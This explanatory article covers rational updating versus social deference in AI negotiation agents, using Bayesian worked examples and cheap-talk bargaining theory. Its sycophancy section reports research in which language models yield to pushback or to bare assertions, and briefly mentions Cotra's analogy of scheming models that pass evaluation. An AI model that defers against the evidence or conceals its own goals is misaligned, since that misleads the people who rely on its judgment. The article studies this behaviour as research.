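# When a Counterpart's Insistence Is Informative: Rational Updating and Social Deference in AI Negotiation

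## What insistence in a negotiation can reveal

Negotiators often refuse to change their offers. A seller, for example, may repeat a price and reject anything lower. The refusal may be evidence of the lowest price the seller would accept, which the buyer cannot see, or it may only be pressure. The difference has begun to matter for AI systems because people now use them to buy and sell. These systems run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it), which have a record of giving way to people who merely sound sure.

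For example, an AI agent has instructions to buy a replacement pump for a workshop that would pay up to $120. The agent offers $80. The seller asks for $100 and says it cannot go lower. The agent offers $85, then $90, and gets the same answer each time. The agent then pays $100.

In what follows, the agent is the AI negotiator whose concessions are in question, and the counterpart is the person or AI on the other side. Insistence covers both of the things this seller did: it repeated a demand in words, and it declined to improve on it in its offers. Quite different sellers would have behaved this way:

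- a seller that paid $98 for the pump and loses money on any sale below that;
- a seller that paid little, but has another customer coming tomorrow with $100;
- a seller with a rule against discounts, which would gain from a sale at $90 and will refuse it anyway, even if the buyer leaves;
- a seller that would take $70 and is bluffing;
- a seller that says "I can't go lower" out of habit, as a figure of speech, and would have come down if the agent had asked once more.

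The agent's reasons for agreeing to $100 are just as unclear. It may have concluded from three refusals that the seller's limit was close to $100. It may have learned nothing from them, but judged that haggling longer while the workshop stood idle would cost more than the $10 still in dispute. Or it may have given way because the seller was firm. Older negotiating software could have reached $100 without forming any belief about the seller. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes formulas that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings designed in 1998, which calculate the next offer from a deadline and the counterpart's behaviour.

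### Limits, evidence and talk

A party's reservation value is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. It is $120 for the workshop and $98 for the first seller on the list. This value is determined by the party's outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. In the bargaining experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tell each AI trader that it can always buy from, or sell to, the open market at its reservation price, so no trader has a reason to accept anything worse. The seller with a rule against discounts doesn't fit the definition neatly, because it would be better off selling at $90 than not selling at all. But for an agent negotiating with that seller, the rule has the same effect as a true reservation value of $100.

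When the buyer's reservation value is above the seller's, the gap between them is the surplus. Any price inside the gap is better for both sides than no deal, and the price determines how they split the surplus. If the pump seller would have taken $70, the surplus is $50, and a price of $100 gives $30 to the seller and $20 to the workshop. If the seller's limit was $100, the surplus is only $20, and the workshop gets all of it. A price of $100 could therefore be a poor result for the agent or the best one available. The agent cannot tell which, because each side's limit is private information that the other side cannot observe.

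Bayes' rule is the standard account of how an agent should learn about such a limit. The agent starts from how plausible each kind of seller was beforehand, considers how likely each kind would be to do what this one did, and shifts its belief towards the kinds more likely to do it, in proportion. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for telling sycophancy from rational learning in language models, sets out the usual terms. The prior is the belief before the evidence, the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. How far the agent should update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a seller with a limit of $98 will nearly always refuse $90. If sellers with a limit of $70 nearly always refuse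 it too, hoping for more, the refusal hardly distinguishes the two kinds, and the agent's belief should barely change. If sellers with the $70 limit usually accept $90, the refusal is good evidence for the higher limit.

The seller's words are weaker evidence than they look. A seller who says "I can't go lower" gives up nothing by saying it and isn't bound by it, and the agent can't check it. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, called communication with these three properties cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, defines it formally as a message that affects payoffs only by changing what the listener does next. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes.

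Turning down $90 carried a risk that talking did not, because the agent might have left. The pump seller's three statements and the three offers it declined should both count as evidence, but most of the evidence probably comes from the refusals. Tone is a further element, meaning how a message is delivered (firm, angry, warm, urgent) as distinct from what it claims or offers. The seller could have stated its $100 price apologetically or curtly without changing the pump or the price.

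### Sycophancy

An agent shows social deference when it concedes more than the evidence warrants because of how a demand is made or who makes it. Researchers call this sycophancy when AI models do it. In everyday English, the word means servile flattery to win favour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a Greek word that joined "fig" and "show" and came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage.

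An early source for the term "sycophancy" in AI safety is Ajeya Cotra's essay *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021). Cotra compares the developers of a powerful model to an eight-year-old heir who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are schemers with plans of their own. The child can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and all of them can pass the interview. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy, which they defined as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test they asked five AI assistants factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a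 mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers traced part of this behaviour to training, because developers tune assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people tend to choose answers that match their own views. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks show the behaviour weakening in the newest models.

Meanwhile, "sycophancy" has come to cover more and more behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted what they found by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers dealt with models openly giving in on a checkable point. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly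 sycophantic). Of these experts, 94% thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, while deference that shows only in tone or in the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21.

Paying an insistent seller's price would be an open concession on the "position" side of this taxonomy. But the seller is not the agent's user and will never rate its answers, so training for user approval does not obviously explain the concession. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give some reason to think that models also defer to people other than their users. They added a false claim to factual questions and varied who made it. Four frontier models followed the claim when it came from third parties as well as from users, and did so more often when the source looked reliable.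 Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. On their account, a sycophantic model gives an assertion more weight than the evidence behind it justifies. That account applies to bargaining more easily than the approval explanation does, although their questions were multiple-choice and involved no opponent with money at stake.

The agent also has no way to look up its counterpart's private limit. In tests on checkable questions, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that yielding closely tracks how hard the user's claim is to verify, and claims about a private limit are among the hardest to verify.

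### Why the transcript and the price are not enough

Miceli-Barone and colleagues print whole negotiations between AI traders along with both sides' true limits, which no real buyer would see. A bakery seller, played by Claude Opus 4.7, says it "can't go below $2.30" for a loaf of bread, but its true limit is $1.32. A banana seller, played by GPT-5.2, calls $1.20 its bare minimum, which is exactly its limit. Another GPT-5.2 seller says $0.95 is the lowest price that covers its cost for a pack of salt, but its true limit is $0.88. Nobody could rank the three sellers by honesty from these statements alone. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each kind of claim is.

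The final price can also be misleading. The bread sold for $2.30, the floor the seller had announced, but the buyer had not given in to the announcement, because it bid before it could read it. In these experiments, both sides submit a message and an offer at the same moment in each round, and the deal closes at the midpoint once the offers meet or cross. Since the seller asked for $2.30, the price could be $2.30 only if the buyer bid $2.30 too.

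In the banana negotiation, the claim did come before the concession, but it gave the buyer no reason to concede. The seller disclosed its floor of $1.20 when the buyer was already bidding $1.40, 20 cents more than the seller needed. In the next round, the buyer raised its bid to $1.55. The record fits several possible explanations, including the influence of the seller's $1.65 asking price, a wish to finish, and plain agreeableness.

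The negotiators' own explanations are no more reliable. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) prints conversations in which an AI bargainer's public message contradicts its payoff. One seller in the paper rejected a final price of 26 that would have left it 3.6 better off, and no trade took place. The refusal came from a mistake, not from a real limit or a successful bluff, so a buyer who took it as a sign of high cost would have been misled.

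An agent's offers may not show what it believed. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI negotiators who received information about the other side's preferences modelled them accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably use that knowledge to make better offers. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. An agent could therefore pay $100 for the pump while its own best estimate of the seller's limit was $75. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, requires the agent to report its current estimate of the counterpart's reservation value with each move, and the counterpart never sees the report. An experimenter can then distinguish an agent that revised its estimate from one that revised only its offer. However, the report is also text the model generates, and it may have little to do with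 how the model chose its price. An agent that did revise its estimate may also have revised it too far because the counterpart sounded firm, and an experimenter can detect this only with a standard for how far the estimate should have moved.

### Warranted and lucky concessions

A concession is warranted if it maximises the agent's expected payoff, given the evidence the agent had when it conceded. The expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Whether the counterpart later turns out to have told the truth does not affect whether the concession was warranted. Shapira and colleagues apply the same rule to factual questions. They judge a revised answer by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes right.

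Suppose the pump seller had sent an invoice showing that it paid $98, in a trade where forged invoices are rare, and the agent then paid $100. If the invoice turns out to be forged, the workshop has overpaid, but the concession was still warranted. Now suppose the seller sent nothing, in a trade where sellers routinely say they cannot go lower and then do, and the agent paid $100 because the seller sounded final. If this seller really had paid $98, the agent got close to the best possible price, but only by luck, because the same habit would lead it to pay $100 to the next seller, whose limit is $70. Scoring by outcome would penalize the first agent and reward the second.

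Much of the research on sycophancy scores models by outcome. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushed back as the most sycophantic behaviour. Scoring by outcome works tolerably well for a textbook fact, because the model could have known better, but an agent buying a pump has no way to know better.

An agent can also be right to concede when it has learned nothing. If an idle workshop loses $30 an hour, the agent may be right to pay $10 to end the haggling even if it is fairly sure the seller is bluffing. Atwell and colleagues point out that deference may bring a model closer to the correct belief if the model generally moves too little on evidence, a case they describe as right for the wrong reason. A buying agent that underreacts to evidence and defers to insistence would seem to judge well when sellers with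 real limits are loud about them, but it would lose good deals with sellers who state real limits quietly.

The standard is hard to apply because it requires knowing how strong the evidence was. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary conversation nobody usually knows the model's starting confidence or how informative the source is, and they leave open how much weight a person's stated confidence deserves. In a bargaining experiment, the experimenter can at least fix the starting belief. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told the bread buyer that the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.35, with every value equally likely, so the chance of a limit at $2.30 or above was about 4% before anyone spoke. They did not tell the buyer how often sellers with low limits claim high ones, and without that figure nobody can say how much the seller's claim should have changed the buyer's estimate.

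## How far a refusal should move a rational bargainer

An agent that knows how often each kind of seller would say or do a given thing can calculate how far to concede. Suppose an agent is buying an item worth $100 to it. The seller's cost, which the agent cannot see, is $40 with probability 0.7 and $80 with probability 0.3. The agent has one offer left, and a seller accepts any final offer that covers its cost.

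Only $40 and $80 make sense as final offers. Any seller who would accept a price in between would also accept $40, and every seller would accept $80, so the agent has no reason to pay more. An offer of $40 succeeds only if the seller's cost is low, so it earns 0.7 × $60 = $42 on average. An offer of $80 always succeeds and earns $20. Without more information, the agent should offer $40 and accept a 30% chance of no deal.

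If p is the probability that the cost is high, the $40 offer earns (1 − p) × $60 on average, while the $80 offer earns $20 whatever p is. The two are equal at p = 2/3. The agent should therefore raise its final offer to $80 only if p rises from 0.3 to above 2/3.

### Three observations and their weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version of Bayes' rule that suits this problem. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 0.3 chance of high cost means odds of 3/7, or about 0.43. Evidence E multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

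P(high | E) / P(low | E) = P(high) / P(low) × P(E | high) / P(E | low)

P(E | high) is the probability that a high-cost seller would produce this evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, so with prior odds of 3/7 the agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2 ÷ (3/7), or about 4.67.

The table applies the rule to three things the seller might do, each taken alone. The percentages are assumptions.

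| Observation | High-cost sellers who would do it | Low-cost sellers who would do it | Likelihood ratio | New probability of high cost | Average gain from offering $40 | Best final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I can't take less than $80" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.30 | $42.00 | $40 |
| Refuses $60 | 100% | 15% | 6.67 | 0.74 | $15.56 | $80 |
| Shows a document proving an $80 cost | 90% | 2% | 45 | 0.95 | $2.96 | $80 |

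The bare claim does not change the agent's estimate because both kinds of seller make it. A seller who is bluffing loses nothing by making it. An agent that ignores the claim still thinks there is a 30% chance that the seller means it, as it did before, so it isn't assuming that the seller is lying.

In a group of 1,000 sellers, all 300 with high costs would refuse $60. Of the 700 with low costs, 105 would also refuse, hoping for more. High-cost sellers therefore make up 300 of the 405 who refuse, or 74%, and the agent should raise its offer to $80. This conclusion is sensitive to the share of low-cost sellers who refuse, which is 15% here. If it were more than about 21%, the likelihood ratio would drop below 4.67 and the agent should offer $40 instead. The share would probably rise if sellers found out that refusing $60 brings an offer of $80.

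The document leaves much more room for error. The agent would still be right to act on it if low-cost sellers could produce one up to 19% of the time, almost ten times the assumed rate. An agent that is unsure of its figures should therefore be readier to concede to a document than to a refusal, even though both justify conceding under the assumed figures. If the agent asks for the document and the seller has none, that is evidence of low cost. High-cost sellers would fail to produce it 10% of the time and low-cost sellers 98% of the time, so the probability of high cost falls to about 0.04.

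None of this shows that $60 was a good opening offer. An agent that offers $60 and then $80 earns $40 from the 59.5% of sellers who accept at once and $20 from the others, or $31.90 on average. It would have averaged $42 by opening with $40, if it could have convinced the seller that there would be no second offer. But once the seller has refused $60, the agent can no longer change its opening offer and can only make the best use of what it has learned.

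The conclusion an agent should draw from a refusal depends on its starting probability as well as the strength of the evidence. Two agents with different experience of a market may start from different probabilities and still agree that a high-cost seller is 6.67 times as likely to refuse as a low-cost one. In a market where only 10% of sellers have high costs, a refusal raises the probability that the seller is high-cost to 0.43, and the agent should stay at $40. Moving to $80 would require a likelihood ratio above 18.

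### Repeated claims

Insistent sellers usually repeat their claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the likelihoods of several pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent of one another given the hypothesis. Separate experiments usually meet this condition, but a seller's repetitions of "I can't go lower" usually don't, so a buyer generally shouldn't count each one as independent evidence.

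Suppose that 80% of high-cost sellers and 40% of low-cost sellers would say it. The first statement then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of high cost from 0.30 to 0.46. An agent that treats the next two statements as new evidence doubles the odds twice more, reaches 0.77 and offers $80. But if every seller who says it once would keep saying it, the second and third statements each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 0.46. At that probability, an offer of $40 earns about $32 on average, $12 more than an offer of $80.

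Repeating a claim adds information when, among sellers who have already made it, one kind is more likely to repeat it. Suppose the agent answers the first statement by threatening to buy elsewhere, and 90% of the high-cost sellers who made the claim stand by it, compared with 30% of the low-cost sellers who made it. The second statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, which brings the combined ratio to 6. The probability of high cost rises to 0.72, and the agent should offer $80. Even if the seller uses the same words, the repetition is informative because the threat would have made most of the bluffers back down.

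Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, has a puzzle that works the same way. Three students each wear a red or a white hat and can see only the other two hats. Their professor asks each in turn whether they know their own colour. They would answer no whatever the hats were, so nobody learns anything, however many times the professor asks. The professor then announces that the hats are not all white and starts again. The first student's "no" now shows that the other two hats are not both white. The second student's "no" then shows that the third hat is red, so the third student says yes.

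Repeated refusals should be judged the same way, by how likely a low-cost seller is to make them. If all 105 low-cost sellers who turned down $60 would turn it down again, a second refusal leaves the probability of high cost at 0.74. If 70 of them would accept the second time, 35 remain alongside the 300 high-cost sellers, and the probability rises to 0.90. The pump seller in the opening example refused $80, $85 and $90, and the later refusals are further evidence to the extent that a bluffer who had turned down $80 would have taken $85 or $90. Because the offers were rising, the three refusals were probably stronger evidence than three refusals of $80 would have been.

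### Refusals when the limit could be anything

With two possible costs, the best final offer jumps from $40 to $80. If the cost could lie anywhere in a range, refusals justify smaller increases. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, survey models in which one side makes offers and the other has a private limit. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, solved a two-round model of this kind, in which each player learns from the other's actions. When the agent is the buyer and makes all the offers, a refusal rules out the lowest costs. If a seller with a given cost is willing to refuse an offer, any seller with a higher cost strictly prefers to refuse it, because it has less profit to lose by waiting. A refusal is therefore a credible signal of a higher cost, and the agent responds by offering more.

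A seller who expects a better offer will turn down a profitable one, so the refusal does not show that the seller's cost is above the price it refused. In these models, the cutoff is the cost at which a seller does equally well by accepting now or waiting.

For example, let the cost be equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent values the item at $100, has just seen the seller refuse $60, and will make one last offer. Let δ be the share of its profit that a seller keeps if it has to wait for the last offer. A seller with cost c refuses $60 if 60 − c is less than δ × (last offer − c). The agent's best last offer lies halfway between the cutoff and $100, since a higher price wins more sellers but earns less from each. Solving the two conditions together gives these results:

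- if sellers lose everything by waiting (δ = 0), the refusal shows a cost above $60, and the agent should offer $80;
- if they keep half (δ = 0.5), it shows a cost above about $47, and the agent should offer about $73;
- if they keep four fifths (δ = 0.8), it shows a cost above about $33, and the agent should offer about $67.

A refusal therefore warrants a rise of $20 in the first case and less than $7 in the last. A refusal is less informative the more easily the seller can wait.

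Sometimes a refusal warrants no concession, because the counterparts with the least to gain from a deal would already have left. Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, studied this in a laboratory with the roles reversed, so that the seller made the offers and the buyer had the private limit. In their worked example, the item is worth between 50 and 400 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer has nowhere else to go and each round of delay shrinks the gains by a fifth, a rational seller opens at about 122, then drops to 86 after one refusal and 62 after two, on the way to 50. If the buyer can instead leave at any time for an alternative worth 50, the buyers who value the item least leave at once. The seller then has no reason to think that a buyer who refuses and stays is one of them, and should ask 175 and never lower the price.

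The people who played the seller cut their prices after the first round by much more than the theory allows, both with and without the alternative. After each refusal, Chang and colleagues also asked them for the lowest value they thought the buyer could have. The individual answers were much the same in both settings, and many sellers named a value so low that a buyer with that value should already have left. These sellers had apparently not worked out which buyers would still be there to refuse. Poor pricing skills don't explain the result, because in a supplementary treatment with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the average price was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

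This is evidence that people can concede too much to a refusal even without pressure from tone or flattery. But the theory's standard assumes that everyone is fully rational and expects everyone else to be. In the experiment, some buyers with an alternative stayed and refused, and prices fell so fast that this was often the right choice. Some of the price cutting may therefore have been a sensible response to the buyers the sellers actually faced.

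### Changing a belief and changing an offer

The size of a concession is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned, because an agent can learn a great deal from a refusal and still be right not to raise its offer. If 25% of low-cost sellers would refuse $60, instead of the 15% in the earlier example where cost is $40 or $80, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of high cost from 0.30 to 0.63. An offer of $40 is still better, earning about $22 on average, compared with $20 for an offer of $80. For an agent that starts at 0.60, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 raises the probability to 0.69, and the best offer rises from $40 to $80.

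The threshold also depends on which offers the agent may still make. The example lets the agent go back to $40 after offering $60, as in the models that Ausubel and colleagues survey, where a refused offer lapses. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, forbids such retreats, so the agent could only stay at $60 or go higher. Staying earns (1 − p) × $40, so $80 becomes the better offer once p passes 1/2, and a likelihood ratio of 2.33 is enough. An agent that puts p at 0.63 should raise its offer under this rule and drop to $40 without it.

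Delay can justify a concession by itself, as it did for the idle workshop. Bonanno describes a union that demands a wage of 60 or 50 from a firm whose profit before wages is 100 with probability 0.7 and 55 with probability 0.3. If the firm refuses, the union strikes for one period and then makes a last demand. Both sides value a payoff after the strike at 0.6 of the same payoff today. The union does best to demand 60 first. It gets 60 from the high-profit firm and 50 after a strike from the low-profit one, for a discounted average of 51, compared with 50 if it demands 50 at once. If a payoff after the strike is worth only 0.5 of one today, that plan averages 49.5, so the union should demand 50 from the start, even though its belief about the firm is the same.

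The union's later concession is just as hard to interpret. In Bonanno's equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), only the low-profit firm refuses 60. A high-profit firm would keep 40 by accepting, while waiting for the lower wage would be worth only 30. A refusal therefore convinces the union that profits are low, and it reduces its demand to 50. But in the last round the union should ask for 50 whenever the probability of low profits is at least 1/6. That probability was 0.3 before the firm did anything, so a union that had learned nothing from the refusal would have made the same concession.

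The value of a relationship can have the same effect. Suppose the buyer who values the deal at $100 would also lose future trade worth $80 if the deal failed, and that paying a high price now would not raise later prices. An offer of $40 then earns 0.7 × ($60 + $80) = $98 on average, and an offer of $80 earns $20 + $80 = $100. The buyer should pay $80 even though it still thinks the seller's cost is probably $40.

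An agent may also update correctly and then choose the wrong offer. Zhang and colleagues test for this error by giving the agent the correct probabilities in one condition and the counterpart's true type in another. If the agent still falls short when it knows the true type, the shortfall cannot come from misreading the evidence.

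## When a bare claim about one's limit is informative

In the earlier example, the claim "I can't take less than $80" had a likelihood ratio of 1 because every seller would make it, whatever their costs. Not all real sellers make it, and whether the ones who do tend to have higher costs depends mainly on what a low-cost seller would risk by making the same claim.

### When the two sides want nearly the same thing

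Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender and receiver prefer somewhat different actions.

Suppose a supplier knows how many filters a workshop will need next year, while the workshop knows only that the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The supplier wants the workshop to order 10 more than it needs, and the workshop knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it prefers.

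Exact figures can't be credible here. If the workshop believed them, the supplier would add 10 to the true number. The workshop would then subtract 10, the supplier would add 20, and so on. But a vaguer message can work. Suppose the supplier says "few" when the need is below 30 and "many" when it is above. The workshop orders the middle of the range it hears about, so "few" leads to an order of 15 and "many" to an order of 65. A supplier who knows that the need is exactly 30 would like an order of 40, and both 15 and 65 miss that by 25. If the need is higher, the supplier prefers 65 and truthfully says "many." If the need is lower, it truthfully says "few," because exaggerating would bring an order of 65, which is further than 15 from the order it wants.

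Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, which they call a partition. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the theorem. Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the ranges from the condition that, at each boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. With squared losses, neighbouring ranges therefore differ in length by four times the gap between the two sides' ideal actions. With a gap of 10 filters, the ranges are 30 and 70 long. If the supplier wanted only 5 extra filters, three ranges would be possible, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 or more, a single range would cover everything and the message would convey nothing.

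There is also always an equilibrium, which Farrell and Rabin call babbling, in which the receiver ignores the message and the sender, knowing this, may as well say anything. It is consistent with full rationality, but they think it absurd when two people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

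### Why "this is my lowest" is harder to believe

A seller's bare claim about its limit usually tells the buyer little. The filter supplier wanted the workshop to believe something close to the truth, but a seller haggling over a price wants the buyer to believe that its cost is high, whatever the cost really is. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant in the same position, who would like the better-paid job whether or not she has the ability for it. Her employer can learn nothing from her claim to have the ability, because she would make it either way.

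Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, consider a seller who says "forty-two dollars and not a penny less". If sellers care only about price, no equilibrium can separate the firm ones from those who would take less. Explaining how a seller can credibly claim to be strong therefore requires explaining why another would admit to being weak. Some sellers do admit it, such as rug shops that advertise they are going out of business and car dealers that advertise they have to clear their stock. They accept a lower price because the admission attracts more buyers.

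### Claiming little interest before a double auction

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed how this trade-off between the price and the chance of a deal can make talk informative. In their model, a buyer and a seller talk before a double auction, in which they submit prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A party who claims little interest may get a better price, but may also end the negotiation.

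A simplified example has the same structure. The buyer values an item at $100 or $60, and the seller's cost is $0 or $40. Each possibility has probability 1/2, and each side knows only its own figure. Before bidding, both say "keen" or "not keen". The $100 buyer and the $0 seller have the most to gain from a deal, and they say "keen". The $60 buyer and the $40 seller say "not keen". The two messages then settle which price both sides submit:

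| Buyer says | Seller says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | Keen | Trade at $50 |
| Keen | Not keen | Trade at $70 |
| Not keen | Keen | Trade at $30 |
| Not keen | Not keen | No trade |

In the last case, the buyer bids $0 and the seller asks $100. Neither can gain by changing only its own price, so the breakdown is stable, even though a buyer willing to pay up to $60 and a seller willing to accept as little as $40 could have made a deal.

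A $100 buyer who says "keen" gains $50 with a keen seller and $30 with the other, or $40 on average. Saying "not keen" would raise the gain with a keen seller to $70 but lose the other deal, for an average of $35, so the buyer does better by telling the truth. A $60 buyer averages $15 by saying "not keen". Saying "keen" would reduce that average to $5, because the buyer would pay $50 to a keen seller and have to refuse the other seller's price of $70. The seller's incentives are symmetric.

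More generally, if q is the probability that the seller is keen, a $100 buyer will tell the truth as long as

(1 − q) × $30 ≥ q × $20.

The left side is what the buyer would lose when a lie ends the negotiation, and the right side is what it would save on price when the lie works. The condition holds if q is at most 0.6. In a market where most sellers are keen, pretending to be indifferent is too safe, so nobody should believe a buyer who claims to be indifferent.

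The claims are credible only because some negotiations fail. If the $60 buyer and the $40 seller still traded at $50, a $100 buyer would average $60 by saying "not keen", and everybody would say it. The failures are also a loss, because all four pairings would trade if nobody talked and everyone submitted $50. Talk can therefore be informative without benefiting the two sides. An agent that responds to every "not keen" with a better offer, and never leaves, removes the risk that made the claim informative.

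Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds a related effect in disputes between states. A state that is less ready to fight is unwilling to demand everything, because it might then get less than a more modest demand would have brought. When a state thinks its adversary is unlikely enough to concede everything, it will demand everything only if it would fight, so the bare demand becomes convincing. Like the buyer's "not keen", the demand is only words, but making it risks losing a compromise.

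### When one side sets the price

*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies a different procedure and finds that talk is worthless in the simplest case. The buyer and the seller, who again each know only their own limit, exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. The seller then posts a price for one good, and the buyer takes it or leaves it.

In their example, the good is worth $100 to the buyer with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.40 and $0 otherwise. If the two don't talk first, the seller does best to charge $50 at either cost. A buyer who values the good at $10 then doesn't buy it even when it costs the seller nothing, which loses $3.90 in gains from trade on average.

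The buyer now proposes a code. It will say "A" if its value is $100 or $10, and "B" if its value is $50. After "B" the seller should charge $50. After "A" a seller with a $40 cost should charge $100, since only the $100 buyer could pay enough to cover that cost, and a seller with no cost should charge $10, since most buyers who say "A" can pay no more. If the buyer follows the code, these are the seller's most profitable prices, and both sides do better than without talk:

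| | No talk | Buyer follows the code | $50 buyer says "A" and the seller believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's average profit | $11.90 | $15.60 | $7.20 |
| Buyer's average gain | $2.50 | $2.70 | $9.90 |
| Total | $14.40 | $18.30 | $17.10 |

The plan fails because the $50 buyer would lie. If it follows the code, it pays $50 for something worth $50 to it and gains nothing. If it says "A" instead, it has a 60% chance of paying only $10, so it gains $24 on average. Lying can't leave it worse off, because it can decline if the price is $100. The seller can work out that every buyer would say "A", so it will go back to charging $50.

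Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that no cleverer code would do better. However many messages and rounds the two sides have, every equilibrium has a corresponding one in which the messages carry no information and each type of buyer and seller expects the same payoff as in the original. Their proof works backwards from the buyer's last message. Buyers who can afford a high price choose whichever message gives them the best chance of a low one. They never send a message that offers a worse chance, so the seller has no reason to charge a high price after hearing it. Such a message can only make sellers with high costs give up, since the buyer is in effect saying that its value is too low for them to bother with. That may well be true, but the buyer gets no discount for saying it, and those sellers would have made no profit from that buyer anyway.

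The argument also works with the roles reversed, when a buyer makes a final offer to a seller who has said its minimum is $80. If claiming a higher cost only ever raises the offer, every seller will claim the higher cost.

Both papers give each side a private limit, but their results differ partly because the parties arrive at a price in different ways. In a double auction, the right price to submit depends on what the other side will submit, and several outcomes are stable, including no trade at all. Talk can influence which one the two sides reach, so a party that falsely claims not to be keen can lose a worthwhile trade. A seller who posts a price doesn't need to coordinate with the buyer in this way. It will post a price as long as it thinks some buyer might pay more than its cost, and a buyer who lied can still accept. The results also differ because Farrell and Gibbons ask whether talk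 can matter, whereas Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser ask whether it can increase anyone's payoff.

An AI agent's negotiations usually fall between the two procedures, because both sides make offers and either can leave. How informative a seller's claim is depends on how likely the agent is to leave after hearing it.

### Where talk regains its value

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser then show that small changes to the setting make talk useful. The changes give a speaker something to lose by exaggerating, or something to talk about other than how much it can pay.

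A buyer's claim about its limit can be informative when the same parties bargain repeatedly. In one example, a seller with no costs meets the same buyer each round, and the good is worth $4 or $9 to the buyer with equal probability each time. Without talk, the seller always charges $9. With talk, the buyer states its value every fourth round, and the seller charges that amount in that round and the other amount in the next three. A buyer who values the good at $9 but claims $4 saves $5 at once, then faces a price of $9 for three rounds. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, the lower later prices that follow from admitting to $9 are worth about $6.10, so the buyer does better by telling the truth. The seller would also lose by breaking the arrangement, because the price would then return to $9 for good.

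A buyer's bare claim can be informative when the buyer's limit depends on something only the seller knows. A dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost it $30, and the buyer does not yet know the colour. Half of the buyers are sticklers who will pay $40 for their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts who will pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46. If the buyer names a preferred colour before learning which one the dealer has, the dealer charges $40 when the colours match, to keep the sticklers, and $46 when they don't. An enthusiast gains nothing by naming the wrong colour, because it can't tell which answer will bring the lower price. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

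*Several goods or several units.* A seller with two goods asks the buyer which it values more before setting prices. In one example, asking raises the seller's average profit from $335 to $339 and cuts the buyer's gain from $15 to $11. The buyer might prefer to keep quiet, but the seller can announce that it will treat silence as a particular answer. In another example, the seller has two units of the same good, and its profit rises from $21.50 to $22.50 when the buyer reveals how much it values a second unit.

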